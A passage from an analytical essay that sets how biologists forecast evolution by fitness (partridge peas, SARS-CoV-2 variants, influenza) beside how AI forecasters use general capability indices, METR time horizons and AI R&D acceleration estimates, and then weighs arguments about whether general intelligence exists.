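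Under Bonnet and colleagues' 2022 estimates, single traits could also evolve much faster than they usually do. A trait with a heritability of 0.3 could change by up to 0.24 standard deviations per generation, but measured rates in nature rarely exceed 0.03. Selection may be changing many traits slightly instead of one trait a lot. The environment may also be hiding genetic change, an explanation Bonnet and colleagues credit to a 2001 review by Merilä, Sheldon and Kruuk. For example, birds might evolve genes for larger bodies while a shrinking food supply keeps their bodies the same size.

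Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (2026), in *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, separated genetic change from environmental change in partridge pea, a wild annual plant. At three sites in Minnesota and Iowa, they planted seeds from crosses between known parents and counted the seeds each plant produced. The following year, they planted the offspring alongside more seeds from the original crosses. Any difference between the two plantings of the original crosses had to come from the change in year rather than evolution.

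At one Minnesota site in 2015, the plants produced an average of 2.02 seeds for each seed planted. Fitter families left more offspring, which should have raised the average to 2.19 if conditions stayed the same. But 2016 was a worse year, and the original crosses averaged only 0.92. Adding the expected genetic gain of 0.17 gives a prediction of about 1.09 for the offspring, but they averaged 2.08. At the Iowa site a year later, the same calculation gives 1.56, but the offspring averaged 0.41. So even a forecaster who knew how good each year would be would have predicted about half the actual average in Minnesota and nearly four times the actual average in Iowa, although the Iowa figures were imprecise.

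Shaw and colleagues found a clear genetic gain in nearly every planting, as Fisher's rule predicts, but the gains were generally well below the predicted size, and differences between years usually mattered more. Many families that did well in one year also did relatively poorly in the next, so selection in the first year had favoured plants that were not the best for the second.

### Variants of SARS-CoV-2

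Viruses are easier to forecast than peas in some respects. They reproduce within days, and laboratories have sequenced millions of samples of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Researchers usually express a variant's relative fitness as the difference between its growth rate and a rival's, which is the logarithm of the usual ratio. *Frequency dynamics predict viral fitness, antigenic relationships and epidemic growth* gives the general formula for turning these differences into shares of infections. With two variants and a constant difference, it becomes:

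share after t days = f e^(λt) / (f e^(λt) + 1 − f)

Here f is the new variant's current share of infections, and λ is its advantage in growth rate per day. If f is 5% and λ is 0.10, the variant should cause about 51% of infections after 30 days. The forecast would be about 37% if λ were 0.08 and about 66% if λ were 0.12. A small error in estimating fitness therefore becomes a large error in the forecast within a month.

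*Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency* (Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford, 2024) tested forecasts of this kind for eight countries in 2022, using only the sequences available on the day of each forecast. It compared them with a naive forecast that each variant's share would stay at its latest value. In the United States, the simplest fitness model was wrong by an average of 6.3 percentage points after 30 days, while the naive forecast was wrong by 13.1. Most of the model's forecasts were very close, with a median error of 0.7 points, but a few large errors raised the average.

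The large errors tended to involve new variants, which had few sequences from which to estimate growth, and the estimates often took several weeks to settle. Errors also grew the further ahead the model forecast. Because sequences arrive late, even its estimates for the day of the forecast were off by an average of 2.3 points.

In *Analysis of 6.4 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes identifies mutations associated with fitness*, Obermeyer, Jankowiak and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate the fitness of new variants sooner. Their model treats a variant's growth rate as the sum of the effects of its mutations. If a mutation has already helped several variants spread, the model can estimate a higher fitness for a new variant that carries it, before that variant has had time to spread. Using the model, researchers could have identified the high fitness of the Omicron variant BA.2 by mid-December 2021,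 from just 76 sequences.

The researchers also removed whole variants from the data and estimated their fitness from their mutations alone. These estimates agreed closely with those based on how the variants had spread (a correlation of 0.98, after allowing for the fitness of each variant's parent). This is a partial exception to Ngo's claim that nobody can model fitness in terms of more basic traits. But the model has to learn the effect of each mutation from past variants that carried it, and it doesn't account for how mutations change one another's effects.

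The model's forecasts were reliable for one to two months for the variants that most worried health authorities. When they failed, it was usually because a new strain had appeared, and the model then typically needed about two weeks to become accurate again. No estimate of the existing variants' fitness could have prevented these failures, because the strain that went on to win did not yet exist when the forecast was made.

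A variant's fitness also changes as people become immune to it. *SARS-CoV-2 evolution on a dynamic immune landscape* estimated each variant's relative fitness from the number of people still susceptible to it, compared with its rivals. Its calculations closely matched when several variants rose and fell in 2022 and 2023. This was a comparison with past data, not a forecast, but it suggests why assuming a constant growth advantage works for a month but not for a year. As a variant spreads, it leaves fewer people susceptible to it, which lowers its fitness.

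### Influenza a year ahead

Influenza forecasters have to look further ahead, because the World Health Organization chooses the strains for each vaccine about a year before the season it is for. The subtype H3N2 is especially difficult to forecast because it evolves fastest.

An early fitness model from 2014 scored H3N2 strains higher for mutations that help them escape antibodies and lower for mutations likely to damage the virus. It correctly predicted growth for 93% of the groups of related strains that became more common over the following year. That figure alone doesn't show that the model was accurate, because a model that predicted growth for every group would score 100%. On a smaller dataset for another subtype, H1N1, the model was right about 88% of the groups that grew and 63% of those that declined.

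Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues (2021), in *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses*, asked a simpler question: if a new mutation is spreading, will it keep spreading? They found 120 cases in which a new mutation in H3N2 had reached about 30% of samples. On average, these mutations then stopped becoming more common, and after two months they were about as likely to have fallen as risen. The chance that a mutation eventually took over was close to its current frequency, which is what we would expect if luck alone decided. (In the newer H1N1 virus, mutations did slightly better than luck.)

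They also examined a popular substitute for fitness, which measures how densely a strain's part of the family tree branches. It hardly helped to predict which mutations would take over, but it was good at choosing strains that resembled future viruses. They found that it succeeded because it tends to choose typical strains, which are closer to the future population than the average strain is. A sequence made by taking the most common amino acid at each position did just as well, without any estimate of fitness. A fitness model can therefore forecast well for reasons unrelated to fitness. To detect this, forecasters need to compare the model with a simple method that doesn't estimate fitness.

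Huddleston and Bedford (2025), in *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy*, report that forecasting H3N2 six months ahead instead of twelve cut the average error by three quarters. Faster vaccine production could let health authorities choose strains later and use these shorter forecasts.

Biologists may also be able to predict which changes are possible even when they can't predict when one will succeed. Turner, Pattinson and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the antigenic evolution of seasonal influenza viruses using phylogenetic convergence*, studied the mutations that had caused major changes in how antibodies recognise H3N2. Before each change, the mutation responsible was nearly always on a short list of mutations that selection already seemed to favour, because they had arisen independently in several branches of the virus's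 family tree. A vaccine designer could prepare for every mutation on such a list.

### A die and two coins

More data and better models might improve these forecasts. But Doulcier and colleagues argue that even the best data won't give us a general fitness value that both explains why some organisms do better than others and predicts how they will do in the long term.

Any single number leaves out information. For example, a fair die has an average roll of 3.5, and so does a loaded die that lands only on one and six. For organisms, a suitable average can account for some differences of this kind, but only while certain environmental conditions hold.

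To show how it can misbehave, they describe a game with two biased coins. Suppose the red coin lands heads 90% of the time and the blue coin 10%. You earn a point for each head. In the first version of the game, you roll a die before every toss, and use the red coin if the number is even and the blue coin if it is odd. Your long-run average is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

points per toss. After a thousand tosses, it will almost certainly be between 0.45 and 0.55.

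In the second version, you roll the die only once, before the first toss, and keep the same coin throughout. Your long-run average will be either 0.9 or 0.1. If a thousand people play, their scores will average about 0.5, but that doesn't help anyone predict their own score. In this comparison, you stand for a pale moth, the red coin for a pale wood and the blue coin for a sooty one. Once a factory has permanently darkened the bark, half of an average over pale and dark woods comes from conditions that no longer exist.

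A third version is closer to most real environments. Before each toss, you roll a die and switch coins if you get a six. The long-run average chance of heads is again 0.5, whichever coin you start with. But if you are holding the red coin now, your chance of heads on the next toss is 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.1, or about 77%. Five tosses ahead it is about 55%, and ten tosses ahead about 51%. You therefore need to know which coin you have to predict the next toss well, but the long-run average is enough for tosses in the distant future. Pence and Ramsey's formula for long-run growth gives this kind of long-run average.

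### Scope, resolution and mutation

We could respond to the second game by considering a longer period. If factories eventually close as well as open, over enough centuries the woods will be dark at some times and pale at others, and an average over both will predict how moths do in the long run. Doulcier and colleagues reply that mutation creates a new problem over such a period.

Suppose 1% of young moths in each generation switch colour by mutation, far more than is realistic, and ignore selection. After ten generations, about 91% of a dark moth's descendants are still dark. After a hundred, 57% of a dark moth's descendants are dark, compared with 43% of a pale moth's, and after three hundred both figures are about 50%. From then on, the two families have the same mix of colours and grow at the same rate. If the woods take that long to change back and forth, a fitness value that covers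 both kinds of wood will be the same for dark and pale moths, so we can't use it to determine which is fitter.

A fitness value that covers more environments is therefore less able to distinguish between types. It has to refer to a period long enough for all of those environments to occur, but short enough that the descendants of the two types being compared don't turn into one another. For some sets of environments, no period meets both conditions.

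Organisms make this worse by changing their own environments. Weeds that colonise a cleared forest help to form the soil in which ferns later replace them, so a fair comparison of the two has to cover the whole cycle of clearing and regrowth. As an extreme case, Doulcier and colleagues compare mammals with cyanobacteria, the microbes that oxygenated the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago. That comparison would have to cover a period long enough that even the atmosphere could change back, and over that period every living thing would have the same fitness.

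Their conclusion is right, but the two families of moths can still differ in size. Suppose the wood is dark at first, and the dark moth's family becomes twice as large as the pale moth's before mutation mixes the colours. Both families then grow at the same rate, so the dark moth's family stays twice as large. But this difference depends on the colour of the bark at the start, so the number of descendants can't serve as a general measure of fitness either.

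### Adaptive dynamics

Doulcier and colleagues recommend adaptive dynamics, a family of methods that doesn't need a general fitness value. Biologists start with a resident population and ask whether a rare mutant would spread in the environment the residents create. The mutant's growth rate while it is rare is called its invasion fitness. If the mutant takes over, it becomes the new resident and changes the environment, so the biologists repeat the calculation for the next mutant.

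Suppose the trees in a forest are all the same height and each leaves one surviving offspring on average. If they are 10 metres tall, an 11-metre mutant gets more light and leaves 1.05, so it spreads. Among 11-metre trees, a 12-metre mutant leaves 1.03 and also spreads. Among 12-metre trees, a 13-metre mutant leaves only 0.98, because growing the extra wood now reduces its offspring more than the extra light increases them. We can predict that the trees will stop getting taller at about 12 metres, even though an 11-metre tree has no single fitness value, because it leaves more offspring than its neighbours in a forest of 10-metre trees and fewer in a forest of 12-metre trees.

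This method makes long-term predictions by combining a series of short-term ones, each with its own environment. It works best if mutations are rare enough for one takeover to finish before the next begins. It also requires a model of how residents change the environment, which biologists have for simple cases but rarely for a whole forest. Doulcier and colleagues call the method "no silver bullet" and say that where its assumptions fail, there may be no single number that predicts evolution accurately. Biologists might then have to work with separate birth and death rates.

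### How far the argument reaches

The argument refutes the idea of a fitness value that holds in every environment and over any period. It doesn't rule out fitness values for a stated environment and a short period, which the people who make the argument accept. In the second game, 0.5 is a useless forecast for any single player, but someone who has watched twenty tosses can almost always tell which coin is in use, and can then forecast the next thousand very accurately. The SARS-CoV-2 forecasters similarly estimate growth from the last few months and project it over the next month.

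How soon mutation blurs the difference between types also depends on the organism. The woods where peppered moths live darkened and recovered within about 150 years, or roughly 150 moth generations. If one moth in 100,000 switched colour by mutation each generation, only about 0.15% of a moth's descendants would have switched by the end, and the two types would still be easy to tell apart. Average fitness over the whole cycle would still be a poor forecast, because it would miss both the rise of the dark form and its fall.

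A short horizon doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. Forecasts for partridge peas covered a single generation and still failed, while forecasts for SARS-CoV-2 worked over several generations of infection. One reason is that the virus forecasters predicted only relative success. A lockdown slows every variant, so it has little effect on their shares, whereas a dry summer directly changes how many seeds a pea plant leaves. Another reason is the size of the differences in fitness. A variant that gains 10% a day on its rivals will usually spread despite small changes in its surroundings. At the Minnesota site, the peas' genetic gain was only 8%, while the change from one year to the next cut seed production by more than half.

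## How well general capability scores predict AI progress

AI forecasters can use a general score to predict how a model will do on a test it hasn't taken, how high future models will score, or what will happen outside tests, such as how much software will be released by companies. So far, general scores have been most useful for predicting other scores and least useful for predicting what happens outside tests. As with the influenza models, forecasters have to compare each forecast with a simpler one that doesn't use the score.

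### Tests that a model hasn't taken

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses curves to convert an index value into benchmark scores. The curves match the recorded scores well, but Epoch AI fitted them to those same scores, so the match doesn't test whether the index can predict new ones. Studies that hid some of the scores are better evidence. Kearns predicted scores on a hidden task better from a model's other scores than from its size, and the version of the index with four abilities predicted hidden scores better than a version with one. A general score therefore helps predict performance, but it leaves out information that would improve the predictions.

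Scores on a new benchmark are harder to forecast because the forecast also depends on the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which nobody can estimate until a few models have been tested on it. Suppose a model with an index value of 150 scores 20%. A model at 170 might then score anything from just over 20% to nearly 100%, depending on the slope. If a model at 160 scores 50%, the S-shaped curve through the two results predicts a score of 80% for the model at 170.

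Results on Epoch AI's benchmark SpireClimb, in which models play the video game Slay the Spire, depend heavily on the game's difficulty setting. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs, GPT-6 Astra won 17%, and the other models won almost none. The highest index value has been rising by about 15 points a year, or seven to eight points in six months. With that gain, the best models' win rate came close to its maximum at the base difficulty but remained low at the hardest, and nobody could have predicted this difference from the index alone.

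Saturated benchmarks can make forecasts look more impressive than they are, because even without an index, anyone can predict the next model's score to within a point or two.

When two models have similar general scores, an index for a particular kind of task can better predict which will do well at that task. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A company using the general index to choose between them for coding would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

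Both gaps are small compared with the usual uncertainty. In December 2025, the top three models on the index scored within two points of one another, and their confidence intervals, each seven or eight points wide, overlapped heavily.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer method that gives better-justified intervals and lets Epoch AI compare two models directly.

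### Extending the index's trend

The simplest way to forecast the index itself is to extend its trend. Epoch AI looked at 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 results that had set a new record. The lines fit best when they met at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it, nearly twice as fast (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.1 times). The date is uncertain by many months, and Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve, so the change may have been gradual.

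The faster growth roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A forecaster in April 2024 who extended the earlier trend from GPT-4 Turbo, then the best model at 127, would have predicted a top score of about 141 for November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 that month, 13 points above the forecast. That gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the old pace. The SARS-CoV-2 forecasts failed in a similar way when a strain appeared that was not in the data.

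The newer slope has been much more accurate. Extending it from Gemini 3 Pro gives 168 for late October 2026, and Mantell and Stewart reported a top score of 169 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The old slope would have given 162, and a forecast of no change would have given 154. Epoch AI has given Astra both 166 and 169, so this check is accurate only to within about three points. Even so, the index's trend was a useful guide for eleven months in which no change in training methods disrupted it.

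A single company's models can deviate from the trend sooner. In April 2026, Anthropic used its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, to fit a line to its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose about 13.6 points a year. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was about one point above the line, within the margin of error. Claude Mythos Preview, announced nine days before Opus 4.7, was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

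After that, it was hard to know which trend line to extend. If the slope changed at Claude Opus 4.5, it increased from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it changed one model later, at Opus 4.6, it increased from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The second increase is larger because the new slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. METR later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This supports the lower of the two earlier estimates, although METR's estimate uses some of the same models.

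METR's figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. On Epoch AI's public index, the top score rose at about 16 points a year between November 2025 and October 2026, hardly faster than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Forecasts for products that customers can buy may therefore need a different slope from forecasts for the models inside a laboratory.

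Experts who did more than extend a trend line also had trouble predicting AI progress. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Time horizons and the end of METR's tasks

Time horizons have grown exponentially, so forecasters extrapolate from their doubling time. METR's long-run figure was about seven months, and the trend was speeding up by February 2026, as Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported. Epoch AI's index provides another estimate. At launch, a five-point gain on the index roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon, so a rise of 15.5 points a year implies a doubling about every 3.9 months.

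The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025 and extends it at both rates. The last column gives METR's estimates, with confidence intervals, for the best models released in those months, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

| Month | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.9 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2.3 hours | 4.7 hours | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 20) |
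| April 2026 | 3.5 hours | 10.2 hours | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

Forecasts based on the long-run doubling time were far too low within fourteen months. Figures based on the index's rate were closer, but only the April figure is a real forecast, because Epoch AI estimated the slope from data through December 2025. The April comparison is also rougher because METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026.

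The index is a much weaker guide to a particular model's time horizon. In Epoch AI's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 scored within 0.6 points of each other on the index, but their horizons were 39, 122 and 91 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 had almost the same index value, but METR's best estimate of the horizon was twice as long for Opus 4.5. The uncertainty intervals for the horizons are wide, but the pattern fits Anthropic's focus on coding and other long tasks. If METR can still measure a model's time horizon, it is therefore a better guide than the index to how long a programming job the model can handle.

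By April 2026 METR could hardly measure Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. The January update had raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but Mythos Preview succeeded at too many of them. If the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model completes 70% of them, METR has no longer tasks to show how quickly its success rate falls. The model's horizon would be about 37 hours if each doubling of length halves its odds of success, but about 24 hours if each doubling cuts the odds to a quarter.

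METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, was about 12 hours. That is inside the interval for Mythos Preview, so the time horizons alone were weak evidence of a jump that was clear on Anthropic's index. An index can avoid this problem for longer because its makers can keep adding harder benchmarks, but they have to find sound ones. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026 and verified one, judged three to be flawed and had too little information to judge the other four.

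### From test scores to finished work

Epoch AI has also tested six models on eleven tasks from its own work, ranging from graphic design to short research reports, giving them about as much background information as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first, and that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. This is roughly the order we would expect from the index. But no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards, and the models did worst on open-ended work such as designing informative experiments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a later round with these models, the two highest on the index, in which again none met the standard for an employee. An employer could use the index to choose which models to try, but would have to try them to learn whether their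 work was good enough.

The gap between performance and results is even larger across the software industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. In Arnold's terms, AI had a large effect on performance, which had a much smaller effect on the outcome.

Bottlenecks could produce a gap of this size. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and waiting for approval. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the time per release falls by 23%, which allows 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, releases could rise by only 56%. A forecaster who knew how fast coding was improving, but not how much of the work was coding, could therefore be badly wrong.

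Some of the additional code may also be worth less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. METR's (2026) survey of technical workers separates gains in speed from gains in value for the same reason. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the time saved is worth little if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

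Revenue is another outcome that people compare with the index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Someone could have forecast much of this acceleration from the growth rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, without any test scores. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Their combined revenue grows faster each year even if neither company's growth rate rises, because Anthropic makes up more of the total. If Anthropic starts with 10% of the revenue and grows tenfold a year while OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Natural selection raises a population's average growth in the same way, as the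 faster-growing types become more common.

### When AI changes the conditions of the test

Developers see which benchmarks people care about and train their models to do well on them. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can inflate some models' scores on its index, and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more aggressively. The index may therefore understate how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. A forecaster who treats next year's scores as comparable to this year's is assuming that the amount of such training won't change.

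A new test can show whether gains on older tests carry over. Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, and models have been trained on a great deal of text about it. Epoch AI therefore had them play the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but top human players' win rate rises much less, from an estimated 85% to about 95%. So Astra's skill at the original didn't come only from training on text about that game.

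AI can also make an experiment impossible to repeat. In 2025 METR found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, although they believed it was speeding them up. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) explains that METR could not complete a follow-up because many programmers had become so reliant on AI that they refused to work without it, which left no proper comparison group. Some who did take part withheld tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One told METR (2026) "my head's going to explode" at the thought of working without AI for long. If programmers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment will underestimate the benefit. METR plans shorter, more intensive experiments, which people may be more willing to complete.

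The largest feedback comes from AI's role in AI research. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. But much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), so it's unclear how far the result applies to more complex work. Outsiders also can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to protect information that could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

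In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If each normally contributes half and only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of that range, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If these figures are right, AI research has the same kind of bottleneck as software releases, since making researchers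 ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress.

This feedback limits how far ahead anyone can extend a trend. Suppose the index rises by 15 points this year. Over three years, it will rise by 45 points if the pace stays constant, but by about 60 if better models make each year's gain 30% larger than the last. The two forecasts agree for the first year, but by the third they differ by a year of progress at today's pace. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, which slows progress, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to maintain the new pace. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

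The slope of the index now also matters for safety rules. According to Cotra, Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's estimates of the speed-up range from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, so reasonable analysts could disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

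More specific measures may give earlier warning of such changes. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, which results would lead them to expect much faster progress. Both groups thought that models beating human scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of day-long research tasks, would be of little help, since many already expected models to saturate it by 2027. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting directly how much of the company's research AI performs. If that share rises sharply while the index is still on its old line, forecasters will have a reason to expect the slope to change.

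## The argument that relativity to environments defeats general intelligence

Forecasters who extend a trend in general scores assume that an AI system can have more or less general intelligence. Several prominent researchers reject this assumption, because how well a system does depends on where it works and what it is trying to achieve. Put together, their reasons suggest an argument that general intelligence is useless for forecasting:

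1. How well a system performs always depends on its environment and its goals.
2. No way of weighting environments and goals is the correct one.
3. So no system has a degree of general intelligence as such, only a degree relative to somebody's choice of weights.
4. A quantity that has no value as such cannot support forecasts.
5. So general intelligence cannot support forecasts.

Most of the critics defend only the first three steps.

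### The case against general intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence in AI meaningless. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy may be intelligent if you want to win and stupid if you want to lose, and it may work under professional rules but not under college rules. Pinker concludes that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he calls intelligence a "gadget" that solves certain problems in certain environments. (He accepts that IQ tests measure real differences between people, but thinks this is irrelevant to AI.)

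In a 2017 essay, Chollet used similar reasoning to argue against the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself until it far surpasses humans. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the essay at length. Chollet argued that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus and a human's in being human, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. If intelligence depends in this way on a body, an upbringing and a set of problems, improving the brain alone can't raise it without limit, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt can't raise a factory's output.

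In December 2025, LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He made a fuller case with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that humans think they are general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but programs that aren't especially hard to write play far better.

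Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialists to outperform generalists, because a system with limited resources has to divide them among everything it learns, and training on one task can make it worse at another. They doubt that an AI system built to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins as well as one built only for proteins.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no weighting of cognitive tasks is correct. They imagine someone who lists every type of cognitive task, gives each a weight, and combines a system's results into one score. The system might score 3.56 on this "Model X", but there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different score. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. A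 single score therefore leaves out even more about an AI system than about a person.

### General and universal intelligence

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, responded to LeCun's podcast remarks by saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he calls a system general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models are roughly like this. He also draws the opposite lesson from LeCun about chess, because brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented the game.

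Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The reply is fair because Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. The physicist David Deutsch, in his conversation with Pinker, points out that even the chip in a modern washing machine is a universal computer. With enough memory and the right program, it could compute anything any other computer can, but nobody expects it to learn accountancy. A forecaster needs to know what a system can learn with realistic amounts of time and data.

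Hassabis's distinction exposes a gap in LeCun's argument, though. Carlsen's losses to computers would show that human intelligence isn't universal, but general intelligence only requires success in a wide range of environments, not all of them.

Disagreement about whether general intelligence exists also need not lead to different forecasts about AI. According to Fortune (2026), LeCun and Hassabis both said in January 2026 that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, although only one of them thinks general intelligence exists.

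Yudkowsky, replying to Chollet for MIRI, agreed that performance depends on the environment and said he knew of no major writer on the subject who had claimed otherwise. He objected that this dependence proves much less than Chollet thinks. Chimpanzee and human intelligence both depend on body, upbringing and surroundings, but only humans have walked on the Moon. If depending on an environment kept intelligence within narrow limits, humans couldn't be much smarter than chimpanzees.

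### Where the weights come from

Chollet cited the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. But the theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, and the real world contains far more patterns than a random selection of possible problems would. Yudkowsky shows why this matters by comparing ways to predict coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from the tosses so far:

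P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Here M is the number of heads so far and N is the number of tails. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule will do almost as well as the fixed rule after a couple of hundred tosses. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the fixed rule never improves. After 7 heads in 100 tosses, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 8/102, or about 8%, while the fixed rule still puts it at 73%.

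A person is more general than either rule. If the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, but a person soon predicts each toss with near certainty. Learning from past tosses wouldn't help in a world where the past had nothing to do with the future. We don't live in such a world, so we have a reason beyond taste to give more weight to environments with patterns.

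That reason rules out many weightings but leaves many others. It doesn't settle how much legal work should count compared with animation, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's two models could both be sensible. But a forecaster usually wants to know something more specific, which helps to choose between them. Suppose Model X weights tasks by the hours people spend on them, and Model Y by the wages people earn for them. A system that is good at routine office work might score 60% on X and 40% on Y. We should use X to estimate how much working time the system could save, and Y to estimate how much it could cut employers' wage bills. Neither score is arbitrary once we know what we want to forecast. We can also ignore weightings that are irrelevant to any forecast we care about, such as one that counts performance on Venus, where Chollet's athlete would die at once.

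Some questions, such as "How intelligent will AI be in 2030?", are too vague to determine any weights. For these questions, the critics are right that any single number would be arbitrary.

Other questions are clear, but nobody yet knows how much weight each skill should get. Deutsch imagines someone in 1900 asking what knowledge the world will need to produce plenty of electricity in 2000. Nobody would have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom, so a test of the relevant skills would have given no weight to understanding uranium. Deutsch concludes that a machine unable to think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power. This gives forecasters a reason to value breadth. If we don't know which subjects will matter, a system that can learn many unrelated ones is a safer bet than one that leads only in those that seem relevant today.

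### Degrees of generality

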